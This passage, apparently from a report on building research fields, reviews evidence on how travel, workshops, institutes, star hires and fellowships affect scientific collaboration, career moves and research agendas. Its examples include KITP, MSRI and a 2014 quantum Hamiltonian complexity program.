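The price of travel affects how much researchers who live far apart work together. Between 1993 and 2012, the low-cost carrier Southwest Airlines opened new routes across the United States. Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, matched these routes to universities within 50 miles of an airport and followed more than 20,000 scientists, mainly chemists. After Southwest connected two universities, collaborations between their chemists rose by 30 to 110 percent, depending on the estimation method. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), puts the increase at about 50 percent.

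Good scientists in weak local departments benefited most from the new airline routes, and the new projects tended to be more original. Women did not seem to benefit. Airlines choose routes for commercial reasons and might favor cities whose universities are growing anyway, which could produce a false result. Catalini and colleagues ran several checks for this and still found the effect. So a program's funder could probably get more joint work by setting aside some money for participants to visit each other after the program ends.

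Some institutes organize the later meetings themselves. Since 2007 the American Institute of Mathematics has invited groups of four to six researchers to work on an ambitious problem over several week-long meetings. It also runs one-week workshops for larger groups. The institute reports averages of 3.9 publications per small group and 2.7 per workshop, according to an award record on Grantome.

The difference is larger when we allow for the number of people. The institute expected about 4,000 participants in 96 workshops and 262 small groups over five years. If a small group has five members, a workshop has about

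(4,000 − 262 × 5) ÷ 96 ≈ 28 participants

If each small group meets three times, it produces 3.9 ÷ (5 × 3) = 0.26 publications per person-week, compared with 2.7 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.10 for a workshop.

This doesn't show that small groups are a better use of money. Their members presumably know each other and have a plan before they apply, so they might have written some of the papers without help. People at a workshop have to meet first, and some of the small groups may have formed through those conversations. It works best to hold a large meeting where researchers can find partners, followed by small ones where they can finish the work they start together.

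A single institute can offer both kinds and employ researchers too. In the year to August 2014, the National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis in Tennessee held 19 working group meetings, averaging about 12 people, and 8 larger workshops. It also had 18 postdocs and 6 visitors on sabbatical, according to its evaluation (NIMBioS, 2014). The institute aims to keep people from the local university and the nearby national laboratory to about 15 percent of participants, which seems wise, since people mainly lost partners at other institutions when the conference was cancelled. The evaluation draws on surveys, participants' own reports and publication records. These sources can show that people wrote papers and were satisfied, but not what they would have done without the institute.

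### Does KITP's first place show that programs work?

KITP supports its case with the 2007 study that ranked it first for research impact. The study starts from the *h-index*, the largest number *h* for which a group has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Large institutions have an advantage on this measure because they publish more. Kinney (2007), in *National scientific facilities and their science impact on nonbiomedical research*, corrected for this by dividing the h-index by the number of papers raised to the power 0.4. From 1990 to 1998 KITP had 972 papers and an h-index of 103, so its score was

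103 ÷ 972^0.4 ≈ 6.6

The astronomy department at Berkeley scored 6.3 and Harvard 6.15. KITP's lead is small, since an h-index of 99 would have put it level with the Berkeley astronomers. Scores also vary widely by subject. Papers from American astronomy departments scored 5.1 as a group, compared with 4.0 for physics departments and 2.3 for mathematics departments. Kinney therefore warned against comparing single-discipline institutes with much broader institutions, which is what KITP does when it claims to outrank whole universities.

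The more serious problem is still that KITP chooses visitors who are already successful. Many authors with a KITP address had jobs elsewhere, according to a footnote to the ranking. Berkeley's astronomers, who work in an ordinary university department, scored almost as high as KITP. A paper also counts in full even if the program had little to do with it, as with the 1996 paper on the accuracy threshold.

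KITP would therefore have scored well even if its programs had added nothing. A better test would compare applicants KITP barely accepted with those it barely rejected, and it turns away enough applicants to make this possible. If the accepted applicants went on to write more with new coauthors than the rejected ones did, KITP could reasonably credit its programs. It could also look at people who accepted an invitation but had to cancel for reasons unrelated to their work, much as the hurricane study did.

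### How long results take

Most evaluations come too early to capture much of what a program produced. The International Center for Materials Research, on the same campus as KITP, has surveyed former participants in its workshops, schools and research visits every year since 2006. Lenaburg, Sciaky and Pollock (2013) report in *Outcomes from research collaborations* that participants from 2004 to 2009 eventually listed 243 publications. If the center had stopped asking in 2009, it would have missed 69 percent of them. Some of the missed papers were already out by then but not yet reported, but 37 percent of all 243 appeared in 2010 or later.

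Participants listed 363 publications and 936 other outcomes, such as shared samples, joint proposals, patents and job offers. These counts cover only the people who answered the survey. Just over half of the 2,475 participants ever did, and 481 of them reported at least one outcome. The survey had no comparison group, so it is much better evidence of how long results take than of how many the center caused.

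The other studies also suggest that the kind of result to expect depends on when you look:

| Study | Contact | Joint work counted | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | 90-minute session | Grant applications | Within about five weeks |
| Campos and colleagues | Four-day conference | Working papers and articles | One to about four years later, the period studied |
| Catalini | Labs in one building | Articles | From two years after the move |
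| Lenaburg and colleagues | Workshops, schools and visits | Articles, proposals, patents and other outcomes | More than half reported after three years |

A program's one-year reunion is thus a good time to count drafts and grant applications, but too early to count papers. The materials researchers recommend tracking participants for up to ten years, which costs little compared with the program itself.

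Temporary programs are much better than permanent institutes at creating new ties, because each program brings together people who haven't met. The staff of a permanent institute soon know each other, and after a few years they will find new partners mainly among visitors and new recruits. A conference can also introduce people, at much lower cost, if they already work on the same subject. A semester-long program is easiest to justify when participants come from different fields and first have to understand each other's problems.

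A permanent institute is better for sustained joint work. Labs in Paris that became neighbors took two years or more to start publishing together, and researchers at a permanent institute have that time. They can also stay in close contact, which seems to lead to the best papers. Participants in a program have to rely on visits and small meetings, though the evidence suggests these are often enough to continue a partnership. A five-year institute would be just long enough, since its researchers would have about three years left if they took as long to start publishing together as the Paris labs.

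## Recruiting senior researchers and training new ones

People can write papers together for years without making their field any larger. When a field is short of senior researchers, an employer can hire one from within it, recruit an established researcher from another field, or train a junior one. Hiring from within the field is fastest, but it may not reduce the shortage.

### What a star brings to a department

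A semester program gives researchers already in the field time with colleagues, a break from teaching and perhaps a look at a future employer, but few will change jobs because of it. A permanent post gives them a reason to move, and its funders often hope that appointing someone famous will attract others.

In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) tested that hope in evolutionary biology. They followed 140 departments in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008, counting everyone at a university who published on the subject as one department. They defined a star as someone in the top tenth for earlier papers, weighted by citations in the field's main journals. Of the departments, 106 hired a star from elsewhere. They compared these 106 before and after their first star arrived, using departments without a star to help estimate what would have happened anyway. They did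 not count the star's own papers, except those written with colleagues.

| Group | Measure | Change after a star arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Whole department | Output, allowing for its size | +46% |
| All existing staff | Output per person | No clear change |
| Existing staff on related topics | Output per person | +96% |
| Existing staff on other topics | Output per person | −16%, but could be chance |
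| All new recruits | Average record on arrival | +64% |
| New recruits on related topics | Average record on arrival | +417% |
| New recruits on other topics | Average record on arrival | +53% |

Most of the improvement came from better recruits. The 417 percent increase was from a very low base, and in absolute terms the two groups of recruits improved by similar amounts. Among existing staff, only the 9 percent who had already cited the star's work clearly gained, and they seem to have gained largely by writing papers with the star.

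A general windfall that paid for both the star and other improvements is unlikely to explain why output rose after the hire. Output was flat before the star came, and developmental biologists at the same universities showed no similar improvement. But a star can still bargain for extra posts or bring people along, so Agrawal and colleagues seem right to call their results suggestive.

Recruiting that helps a department may not help the field. The typical recruit had already been publishing for almost ten years, so these departments were mostly hiring established scientists from one another. The number of recruits rose by only 2.8 percent. Agrawal and colleagues think their findings fit redistribution among departments better than overall growth.

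The founder of a new institute may care more about the institute's share. Departments outside the top 25 gained the most from hiring a star, while in the top 25 the output of existing staff fell. A new institute has no reputation, so its first senior appointment probably matters a great deal, as Laflamme's did at Waterloo. That appointment also affects what the institute will study. If the number of posts is fixed, each person hired to work on the star's subject takes a post that would have gone to someone working on another.

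### When leading scientists leave or die

Dismissals and deaths give cleaner evidence of a star scientist's effect than hiring does, because the star doesn't choose them. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the distinguished scientists whom Nazi Germany dismissed. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he found no harm to the output of the colleagues left behind, but a large fall in the output of their departments, which could no longer attract other successful scientists. In evolutionary biology, the average record of later recruits also fell after a star left, by 45 percent. But there the output of the remaining colleagues fell too, by 21 percent per person. This difference might be because scientists now work in teams far more than they did in the 1930s.

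When a scientist dies, the whole field loses them, not just their department. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They compared the stars' coauthors who taught at medical schools with similar coauthors of stars who had not died. After a star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

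That is a small loss for each coauthor, but a star had 47 of them on average. The combined loss was therefore

47 × 0.05 ≈ 2.4 to 47 × 0.08 ≈ 3.8

times the output of an average coauthor, in addition to everything the star would have published. The study leaves out effects on students and postdocs, so the full loss was probably larger.

Coauthors who worked on subjects closest to the star's lost the most. Physical closeness mattered less, and coauthors of stars with good connections to funders lost no more than others. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. If so, moving a leading researcher between universities changes little for the field, since distant coauthors can still exchange ideas with that person. Keeping somebody who was about to leave research, or bringing in somebody new, helps the field much more.

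Leading scientists can also keep others out of a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the subfields of 452 life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those subfields, but people who had never worked with them published more, by an average of 8.6 percent according to the working paper by Azoulay and colleagues. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, drew on different literature and wrote an unusually large share of the highly cited papers.

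The prospect of challenging the stars was apparently enough to deter outsiders, and the stars don't seem to have used their influence over grants or journals to block them. After a star's death, fewer outsiders entered where the star's circle was close-knit or its members controlled funding and publication. These were mature areas of biomedicine, and a young field has fewer dominant figures to deter newcomers. Still, building an institute around one dominant person might make it harder to attract established researchers with different ideas.

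### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The main question about conversion is how many established scientists would change subject, and for how much money.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) provides the best estimate of how far scientists will move from their usual work for a grant. It uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH accepts proposals on almost any topic, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for topics it wants more people to study. For each scientist and call, Myers measured how similar the topic was to the scientist's earlier work and how much money was on offer, then looked at who applied. Larger sums also attract more competitors, which deters some scientists, so Myers adjusted for the competition each scientist would expect. Without this adjustment, the study would have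 underestimated how strongly money attracts scientists.

Even so, money had a weak effect. The *elasticity* of the title is

percentage change in research direction ÷ percentage change in expected funding

and Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, puts it at about 0.1. A 10 percent larger grant would therefore shift a scientist's direction by about 1 percent. The abstract of a draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces, gives the price in dollars. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which it calls "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published paper has no such figure and says only that even a small change requires substantial funding.

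Similarity to researchers' earlier work affected applications far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile. Someone recruiting researchers from other fields should therefore look first for people whose current methods almost fit the new one. Good examples are the specialists in ordinary error-correcting codes whom the Simons Institute brought together with quantum computing researchers in 2024.

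Getting scientists to start on something new is expensive, but many seem to continue once they have started. According to Myers, scientists who won targeted grants changed direction significantly and stayed on the new course. The targeted grants also led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones. In the draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directing scientists this way to be about equal, but the published abstract suggests that the benefits may be larger, because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

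The $1 million figure can't be applied directly to another field. Medical researchers have laboratories, staff and cell lines that suit their present topic, while a theorist may need only time and somebody to talk to in order to change topics. But a move from, say, statistics to AI safety could be much larger than one standard deviation, though nobody has measured this.

Changing fields does not seem to ruin careers, at least for those who stay in research. Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes a study by Jia and colleagues in which scientists who had moved further from their early subject produced higher-impact work, though not more papers per year. The study did not establish that moving caused the higher impact. Scientists may make large changes when they have a very good idea, or when the new field is growing quickly and everyone in it gets cited.

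### A semester as a trial

A thematic program makes it easier to try a new field. Visiting researchers keep their jobs, so they lose only a few months if it goes badly. Tutorials and daily conversation help them learn the subject faster, and they meet people who can later vouch for them. They can also find out whether they enjoy the work.

One mathematician told the National Research Council's committee about three visits to MSRI, totaling about 25 days. The mathematician arrived with an "emerging interest in a new field" and discussed it with colleagues there, who were encouraging and pointed out results and open problems that might be related. Some were related, and these had a major influence on the visitor's first paper on the subject. Programs probably help researchers move into a new field most often in this way, by helping them turn an existing interest into a paper.

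A rough calculation compares the price of this with Myers's estimate. At the earlier figure of $18,300 per researcher-month for the Simons Institute, including an assumed salary for visiting professors, a four-month stay costs about $73,000. If one visitor in ten changes field, each convert costs

$73,000 ÷ 0.1 = $730,000

once, compared with $1 million every year. The host's funder would pay less than half of that, because universities cover most of the salaries. But the one in ten is invented, and if half of the converts would have changed field anyway, the true price doubles. The comparison also flatters the program, because Myers's figure pays for research and a program leaves converts to find money for theirs.

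Continuing the new work is harder once visitors go home. Their departments hired them for their old subject, their students are halfway through theses on it, they teach courses on it, and grant reviewers know them for it. Colleagues who decide on promotion may not be able to judge the new work, or may regard it as a hobby. Switching fields is therefore a real risk for researchers without tenure, though tenured researchers can ignore much of this.

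Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot* describes how Raizen, a physicist, moved into the study of soft materials and later into producing isotopes for medicine. Raizen found it hard to leave the old field because of "inertia, funding, reputation" and because of the people Raizen knew there. Unrestricted money from an endowed chair and internal funds from a supportive university made the change possible, and the new work did not need expensive equipment. Raizen thinks the safe way to change fields is to phase out the old subject slowly while adding the new one.

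Few visitors have an endowed chair, but a program could offer something similar on a smaller scale. It could give those who want to continue a two-year grant that isn't tied to a particular project, or pay for a postdoc to go home with them. A postdoc who knows the new field would also give the visitor somebody to discuss it with. This would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars more per person, but the program would spend it only on people who had already tried the field and liked it.

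A permanent post at an institute devoted to the field frees a researcher from an unsympathetic department. Colleagues there understand the new work, students want to do it, and the director will count it towards promotion. But both sides take a risk, because the researcher may never have worked on the subject. A visit beforehand, like Kitaev's to Caltech, reduces that risk. Some researchers, like Preskill, can move into the field without changing employers.

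### What became of MSRI's research fellows

A semester program trains junior researchers as well as attracting senior ones, and MSRI has surveyed its research fellows about this several times. McClain's *Evaluating MSRI's Postdoctoral Fellowship Program 2016-2023* reports the latest survey, which went to all 220 fellows from those seven years. Web searches helped locate fellows who had changed addresses, and 154 (70 percent) responded.

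About 90 percent of respondents said they worked in academia. Among those in academic research jobs, 44 percent were assistant professors, 14 percent were associate or full professors, and 34 percent were in another postdoc. The evaluation's summary calls the fellowship "crucial" to the new or better jobs of 87 percent of respondents, but that figure includes everyone who answered "somewhat". Only 54 percent said the fellowship had helped them significantly or a great deal. However, some of those who answered "not at all" had not changed jobs since the fellowship, and MSRI had told them to choose that answer.

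The fellows did form new working relationships. Adding up the seven years gives 291 new coauthors for 138 people, or

291 ÷ 138 ≈ 2.1 each

along with 342 papers based on work at MSRI, about 2.5 each. Two fellows may have counted the same paper or coauthor. In the 2019–20 group, whose spring semester moved online in the pandemic, the median fellow gained no new coauthor at all. Sixty-nine percent of all respondents said the fellowship had helped them significantly or a great deal to develop new research directions.

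Fellows rated the mentoring lower than the program as a whole. While 81 percent rated their overall experience very good or excellent, 68 percent gave the mentoring those ratings. The figure was 62 percent for mentoring on their research and 54 percent for mentoring on their careers. One fellow became good friends with their mentor but never discussed mathematics with them, because their subjects barely overlapped. Some fellows suggested choosing their own mentors, and one wanted two mentors in case the main one was hard to reach. Those who rated the research mentoring highly also reported more new coauthors and papers from their stay. The link was moderate, though, and might exist only because fellows whose work was going well thought better of their mentors.

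The relationships often faded. Twenty-two percent of respondents were in touch with their mentor at least every couple of months, 21 percent a few times a year, and 28 percent once a year or less. Eighteen percent were never in touch, and the rest didn't answer. Just over a quarter still did research with their mentor.

An earlier survey covered the fellows of 2009 to 2016. According to McClain, their ratings of the mentoring did not differ significantly from those of the later group. But the share of fellows who came straight from their doctorates fell from 41 percent to 21 percent, so MSRI has been taking people with more experience. The share who wanted much more training in how to collaborate rose from just under a quarter to about a third. The share who wanted more help with grant proposals fell from a third to just over a quarter.

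These careers are good, but they don't show that the fellowship was the reason. MSRI chose the fellows for their promise, and they arrived on average two years after their doctorates, long enough for many to have held another research post. McClain counts it as a success that many later worked at universities in the same group as the one where they had trained, or in a higher group. But some of those groups contain very few fellows, with only four coming from small private departments. As with KITP, comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out would be a far better test. The survey also asked for comments that "may help us make our case to the NSF", so respondents knew that MSRI would use their replies to ask for money.

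### Months of mentoring, years of supervision

Learning to choose good problems takes a long time because the results come in slowly. A fellow can pick a problem in September and be gone by Christmas, before anybody knows whether it was a good choice. A PhD student can pick one that fails, find out why from a supervisor who watched it happen, and choose better the next time. A five-year PhD allows two or three such attempts. If student and supervisor meet weekly for 40 weeks a year, they have about 200 meetings in that time, while a fellow has about 17 in a semester.

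A staff post can offer the same continuity after the PhD, and it also lets junior researchers start supervising others with guidance from someone experienced. Supervision is a large part of what makes a researcher senior, and a four-month fellowship is too short to practice it.

A semester program offers a variety of colleagues. One MSRI fellow wrote of gaining more from having many people in related areas around than from any one of them. The National Research Council's committee thought that fellows in year-long programs could immerse themselves in their subject more deeply than they could at many universities, because the mentors were internationally known. It also noted that young researchers often have their first long stretch of uninterrupted research at an institute.

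So a semester program works best in the middle of a longer period of training. The MSRI results fit this, since a third of those in academic research had gone on to another postdoctoral post. Junior researchers with no supervisor to return to may have a wonderful few months but no further training afterward.

### Do programs only borrow supervisors?

The main objection to funding programs in a field short of senior researchers is that they temporarily move existing researchers without adding new ones. A professor who spends the fall mentoring research fellows in Berkeley is away from their own students and goes back in December. The field then has the same supervision capacity as before, minus whatever the move disrupted.

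Suppose that a program brings in ten senior researchers from the field for four months, and each has three juniors at home. Those juniors would normally receive

10 × 3 × 4 = 120 junior-months of supervision

while the seniors are away. If the program has 16 fellows, it supplies 16 × 4 = 64. The field loses if the juniors at home miss more than 64 ÷ 120, or about 53 percent, of their usual supervision. Most supervisors can hold a weekly video call, so the loss is probably smaller than that. But some of the 16 fellows will have had good supervisors already, and for them the program replaces one mentor with another.

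A program can make better use of a field's existing senior researchers and can bring in others. Supervisors in a small field are scattered, and a junior's own university may have only one, who may know little about the problem the junior has chosen. Spending a few months among ten supervisors gives the junior a chance to find the right one. Some seniors have room for another student but don't know whom to take, and they can find out by working beside the fellows. If such a pair keeps working together after the program, the field uses supervising capacity that would otherwise have been wasted. Many pairs probably won't continue, since just over a quarter of fellows at MSRI still did research with their mentor.

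Recruiting outsiders changes the calculation more, because the new field loses nothing when a statistician or a physicist leaves their students for a semester. If four of the ten seniors come from other fields, only 72 junior-months are at risk in the new field, and the program is a net loss for the field only if its juniors miss 89 percent of their supervision. The outsiders will know too little at first to mentor fellows alone, though they can teach their own methods from the first week. A few may stay in the field and take students. They would be the only new supervisors the program creates.

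The objection also applies to permanent institutes. When an institute hires a senior researcher from another group in the same field, that group's juniors permanently lose their supervisor. The results from evolutionary biology suggest that most star hiring only moves researchers between groups in this way. An institute adds to the field's capacity when it hires someone whose current job keeps them from supervising anyone, such as a researcher at a company that won't let them take students, or when it gives a senior researcher who could teach five people the money to do so. Before making an offer, a founder can check this by asking whom the candidate supervises now and what will happen to those people if the candidate leaves.

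## Setting a research agenda

New supervisors need problems to give their students, and people who have just moved into a field need to know which problems are worth their time. In an established field, they can learn this from textbooks and colleagues. A young field has few of either, so the people who convene it have unusual influence over what everyone works on.

### Persuading people or paying them

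Organizers start to set an agenda when they choose a theme, because the theme determines whom they invite and what those people discuss for months. They can then list open problems, publish a survey, agree on vocabulary and run tutorials. Leading researchers can also direct attention to a problem just by saying that it matters. *Hamiltonian Complexity in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2021), for example, credits Ignacio Cirac, who helped design the trapped-ion quantum computer, in its acknowledgments for pointing out that its subject was important.

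A temporary program can set an agenda only by persuasion, and participants can ignore it once they are home. A permanent institute can pay people to follow its agenda. It can hire specialists in a subject, teach students who haven't chosen a subject yet, fund ideas that outside reviewers would consider premature, and keep a project going for years.

A long grant can do some of the same for a university group. Dorit Aharonov, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University, had a European grant to study quantum Hamiltonian complexity, the question of how hard it is to compute the properties of physical systems. The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes work that extended from the structure of entanglement to cryptography and more precise measurement. The organizers of a temporary program are less free to follow a question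 this way, because they choose their subject and guests a year or more ahead and everyone leaves after a few months.

### A field that came before its program

Quantum Hamiltonian complexity was also the subject of the Simons Institute's program in spring 2014. The program is a good test of how much such programs contribute to a research agenda, because researchers had written down much of the field's agenda before it began.

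A *Hamiltonian* is the mathematical expression for a system's energy. To see why computer scientists care about it, take a puzzle with many rules, such as "at least one of these three bits must be 1". Charge one unit of energy for every broken rule. Then

energy of an arrangement of bits = number of rules it breaks

and the lowest possible energy is 0 only if some arrangement obeys every rule. Finding the lowest energy therefore solves the puzzle. In the quantum version, particles replace the bits and can be in combinations of 0 and 1.

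In a workshop talk in 1999, Alexei Kitaev showed that finding the lowest energy of a system of quantum particles is among the hardest problems whose solutions a quantum computer could check. Even a quantum computer is therefore unlikely to solve every case. Kitaev's proof needed energy terms that involved five particles at a time, which is rare in nature. By 2006 Kitaev and two colleagues had reduced the number to two. By 2009 other researchers had a proof for particles in a line, each interacting only with its neighbors, provided each particle had 12 possible states. By 2013 a proof needed only 8 states. This work did not need a convened program, because Kitaev's result gave researchers an obvious number to reduce.

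Three years before the program, Osborne's review *Hamiltonian Complexity* (2011) described "the birth of a new field" and identified guiding problems for it, including the *quantum PCP conjecture*. Existing proofs showed only that it was hard to calculate the lowest energy very precisely. The conjecture is that it is hard even to estimate it to within some fixed fraction of the number of interactions. If the fraction were 1 percent, a system with 1,000 interactions would allow an error of 10 units. Osborne thought trying to prove the conjecture was worthwhile even if no full proof resulted, because a tool from earlier attempts had already helped with another guiding problem.

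That problem was the *area law*, which says that the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the region's boundary instead of its volume. If entanglement is limited in this way, a short description of the system may be enough. Fifty two-state particles in a line generally take 2^50, or about 10^15, numbers to describe. With a method that gives each particle two small tables of numbers, say 20 by 20, the total is only

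50 × 2 × 20 × 20 = 40,000

Physicists had been using a numerical method of this kind since the early 1990s, and it worked very well in practice. In 2007 Matthew Hastings proved an area law for many one-dimensional systems, which helped explain why. Computer scientists could contribute the proofs physicists needed to show that their calculations would always work.

Osborne also conjectured that the lowest energy of a line of two-state particles is easy to compute, and mentioned that some colleagues disagreed. Organizers could do the same, because a newcomer can do more with a definite claim that experts dispute than with a list of "important areas".

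### What the program added

*Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity*, a survey by Sevag Gharibian, Yichen Huang and Zeph Landau, first appeared on 17 January 2014. They based it largely on the discussions of a Berkeley reading group in spring 2013, a year before the Simons Institute program. It looks like a product of that program because Gharibian and Landau gave the institute as an affiliation.

They wanted to reduce the "language barrier" between computer scientists and physicists, and included a glossary of physics terms. Some of their explanations, slightly simplified, are:

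| Physicists' term | Meaning for a computer scientist |
|---|---|
| Ground state | The best solution to a set of constraints |
| Hamiltonian model | A choice of which kinds of constraint to allow |
| Spin-1/2 particle | A unit of information with two basic states |
| Frustration-free | Some state satisfies every constraint at once |

They also rewrote a known algorithm to rely less on tensors, because computer scientists seldom use them. This kind of translation produces few new results, but it helps people recognize problems they already know how to approach.

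The program seems to have improved the survey. In a later version, Gharibian and colleagues thank Cirac for two talks at the Simons Institute, presumably given during the program, and base a whole section on them. They also added a proof of the one-dimensional area law, with exercises and hints. The published version came out in 2015 and is 124 pages long. A few local people had written most of an introduction before the visitors arrived, and the visitors then helped improve it. This is probably a more reliable way to get a survey than asking visitors to write one from nothing in a semester.

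Aharonov planned to discuss three of the program's questions in a public talk on 3 March 2014, which Bay Area Science listed as *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity*: whether quantum systems found in nature have short descriptions, whether quantum systems remain as complex at high temperatures, and whether the scientific method can test quantum systems that are too complex for anyone to predict. The first two continued Osborne's agenda, since the first is closely related to the area law and the second to the quantum PCP conjecture.

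The National Science Foundation (2014) lists nearly the same three questions in its description of a $1.2 million grant to Berkeley, which ran from September 2014 to August 2019. It is more likely that the program and the grant came from the same group of people, who already knew what they wanted to study, than that the program's agenda attracted the money. A grant that starts in September usually needs a proposal many months earlier, so the applicants probably wrote theirs before the program had achieved much.

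### A two-day workshop and its report

A gathering can also set an agenda for funders. On 28 and 29 October 1999, the NSF held a workshop in Arlington, Virginia, to decide what part it should play in quantum information science. About 25 of the roughly 110 people on the attendance list worked for the NSF, and others came from defense agencies and the European Commission. Talks took up most of the workshop, which also included a two-hour evening meeting with NSF staff. On the second afternoon, three groups discussed algorithms, physical science and hardware for two hours, each with a leader and a note-taker. Everyone then spent an hour discussing what to recommend.

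A steering committee of nine researchers wrote the workshop's report, *Quantum Information Science*. They described 13 areas of opportunity, from new algorithms to precise measurement, and left out citations so that more people could follow the report. They asked the NSF for stable, long-term support, mostly for individuals and small groups, and for attention to young scientists' careers. Excellent students were entering the field, but many had to leave after their doctorates because they couldn't find stable funding. Universities were also reluctant to hire people whose work didn't fit a department. Agreement on which problems mattered would not have helped these students without funding for their work.

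The NSF grant that started Caltech's Institute for Quantum Information began in September 2000, less than a year after the workshop. The institute's founders, Preskill and Kimble, had both been on the workshop's steering committee. The institute spent most of its effort on postdocs, which fitted the recommendation about careers. But several NSF divisions were already supporting related projects before the workshop, so Caltech might have won the grant anyway. The founders' two roles also show a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to advise a funder are often about to apply for its grants.

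Much larger commitments took longer. *Harnessing the Power of the Second Quantum Revolution* (Deutsch, 2020) points to the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018, which aimed to train more people in the field. By then companies and universities were competing to hire people with that training. The workshop had identified the right problem 19 years earlier, but it deserves at most a small part of the credit for the Act, because hardware had since improved and companies had invested heavily.

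Even so, a two-day workshop was probably a good use of time. It cost far less than a semester-long program, and it suited participants who already understood the subject and mainly needed to agree on what to tell a funder. Computer scientists who still had to learn what a ground state is would have needed longer.

### Fashion and forgetting

When organizers ask a field what it should work on, people may name what they are already doing. In 1999 many groups were building small quantum computers with nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses the spins of atomic nuclei in a liquid, because the equipment was familiar and easy to get. The steering committee warned that at room temperature the method would reach a fundamental limit at about ten qubits, since the signal shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. If the committee had ranked approaches by the number of groups using them, this one might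 have ranked high. Organizers can guard against this bias by asking the supporters of each approach what would make them give it up.

The committee also wanted researchers to stay open to unpopular ideas, such as basing a quantum computer on an exotic state of matter, which it thought would "probably not" happen. Michael Freedman, who spoke about related ideas at the workshop, pursued topological quantum computing at Microsoft for many years. A permanent group can keep working on an idea that most people at a workshop would vote against, whether or not the idea succeeds.

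People may also forget a program's agenda once they return to their own students and grants. The National Research Council's committee was more optimistic, claiming that a successful program can affect an entire field "by setting common standards and establishing research agendas". The committee based this claim on its members' experience and the comments people sent them, and didn't check whether researchers who had never attended a program changed what they worked on.

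The National Research Council's best example is from materials science. The Institute for Mathematics and Its Applications held a program on the underlying mathematics in 1984–85, then one on materials themselves in 1995–96. The council reports that work at the second program helped theorists predict the behavior of new materials whose crystal structure changes abruptly. The theorists proposed a material that would combine this change with a magnetic one, and researchers then made alloys that change shape in a magnetic field about 50 times as much as the previous record holders. This is much better evidence than a participant's praise, because others tested the idea and it worked. But the council's committee chose this case because it was a success, and the two programs were 11 years apart, so somebody had to keep the subject going in between.

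### When founders stay in charge

The staff of a permanent institute are less likely to forget its agenda, but they may keep the same one for too long. The founder chooses the first staff, who help choose the next, and all of them have reason to think the problems they work on are important. Azoulay and colleagues' study of what happens after leading life scientists die indirectly tests whether this keeps useful ideas out.

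"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined 3,076 small subfields in which eminent life scientists had been active before they died, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. A typical subfield had only about 60 papers when the scientist died, so it was closer in size to one group's research agenda than to a discipline. Within five years of the death, an increase in papers by people who had never worked with the scientist had made up for the fall in papers by former collaborators.

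According to Azoulay and colleagues, the increase in newcomers' papers after a leading scientist's death was on the subfield's central topics, not on its fringes. The number of papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work rose by about 14 percent, while the number that cited some of it showed no clear change. Papers that later ranked in the most cited 1 percent of their year rose by about 38 percent, and those in the bottom three-quarters hardly changed. Outsiders apparently had valuable approaches to the questions the leading scientist had worked on, but stayed away while that scientist was alive.

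In the abstract of their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders entered only those subfields where they could expect a less hostile reception for "foreign" ideas. An institute can easily create the kind of close-knit circle that kept newcomers out, since it puts a founder's collaborators in one building and lets them hand out jobs and money.

But none of this research was about institutes, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure. In a new field, a well-known founder may attract more outsiders than he or she deters. The findings justify simple precautions but are only a weak reason not to found an institute. A founder could limit the director's term, require that some appointments go to people who have never co-authored papers with the senior staff, and let an outside panel award part of the internal funds.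 Visiting programs can also help if someone other than the founder chooses the visitors.

### Signs to look for within two years

Before a program starts, organizers should record which problems they hope people will work on, who already works on them, and how many papers on them appeared in the previous two years. They can then check later whether researchers have taken up the agenda. They also need a similar topic for comparison, in case the whole area is growing.

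Suppose that the program's topic had 20 papers in the two years before and 36 in the two years after, while the comparison topic went from 40 to 52, an increase of 30 percent. At that rate the program's topic would have reached

20 × 1.3 = 26 papers

so there are 10 more than expected. If participants wrote all 10, the program may have helped them, but the agenda hasn't spread. With numbers this small, a difference of two or three papers could easily be chance.

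Papers take time, so organizers should look for earlier signs as well:

| When to look | Encouraging sign | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Someone who didn't attend starts a course or reading group on the subject | An organizer's former student runs it |
| 12 months | Participants give new students problems from the list | The students had already chosen them |
| 12 months | Grant proposals and job advertisements name the program's questions | The applicants wrote them before the program |
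| 18 to 24 months | People who never attended publish on the listed problems | They had begun beforehand |
| 24 months | Somebody has solved, disproved or replaced a problem on the list | The problem was nearly finished at the start |

The organizers of the 2014 program would have found modest signs by early 2016. The Berkeley grant would have been weak evidence, given when the applicants probably wrote the proposal. In June 2015, three of the four talks planned for the opening day of a workshop at MPIPKS, a Max Planck institute for physics in Dresden, were about Hamiltonian complexity or closely related problems. Physicists were evidently interested, but two of the speakers were Aharonov and Cirac, who were already convinced.

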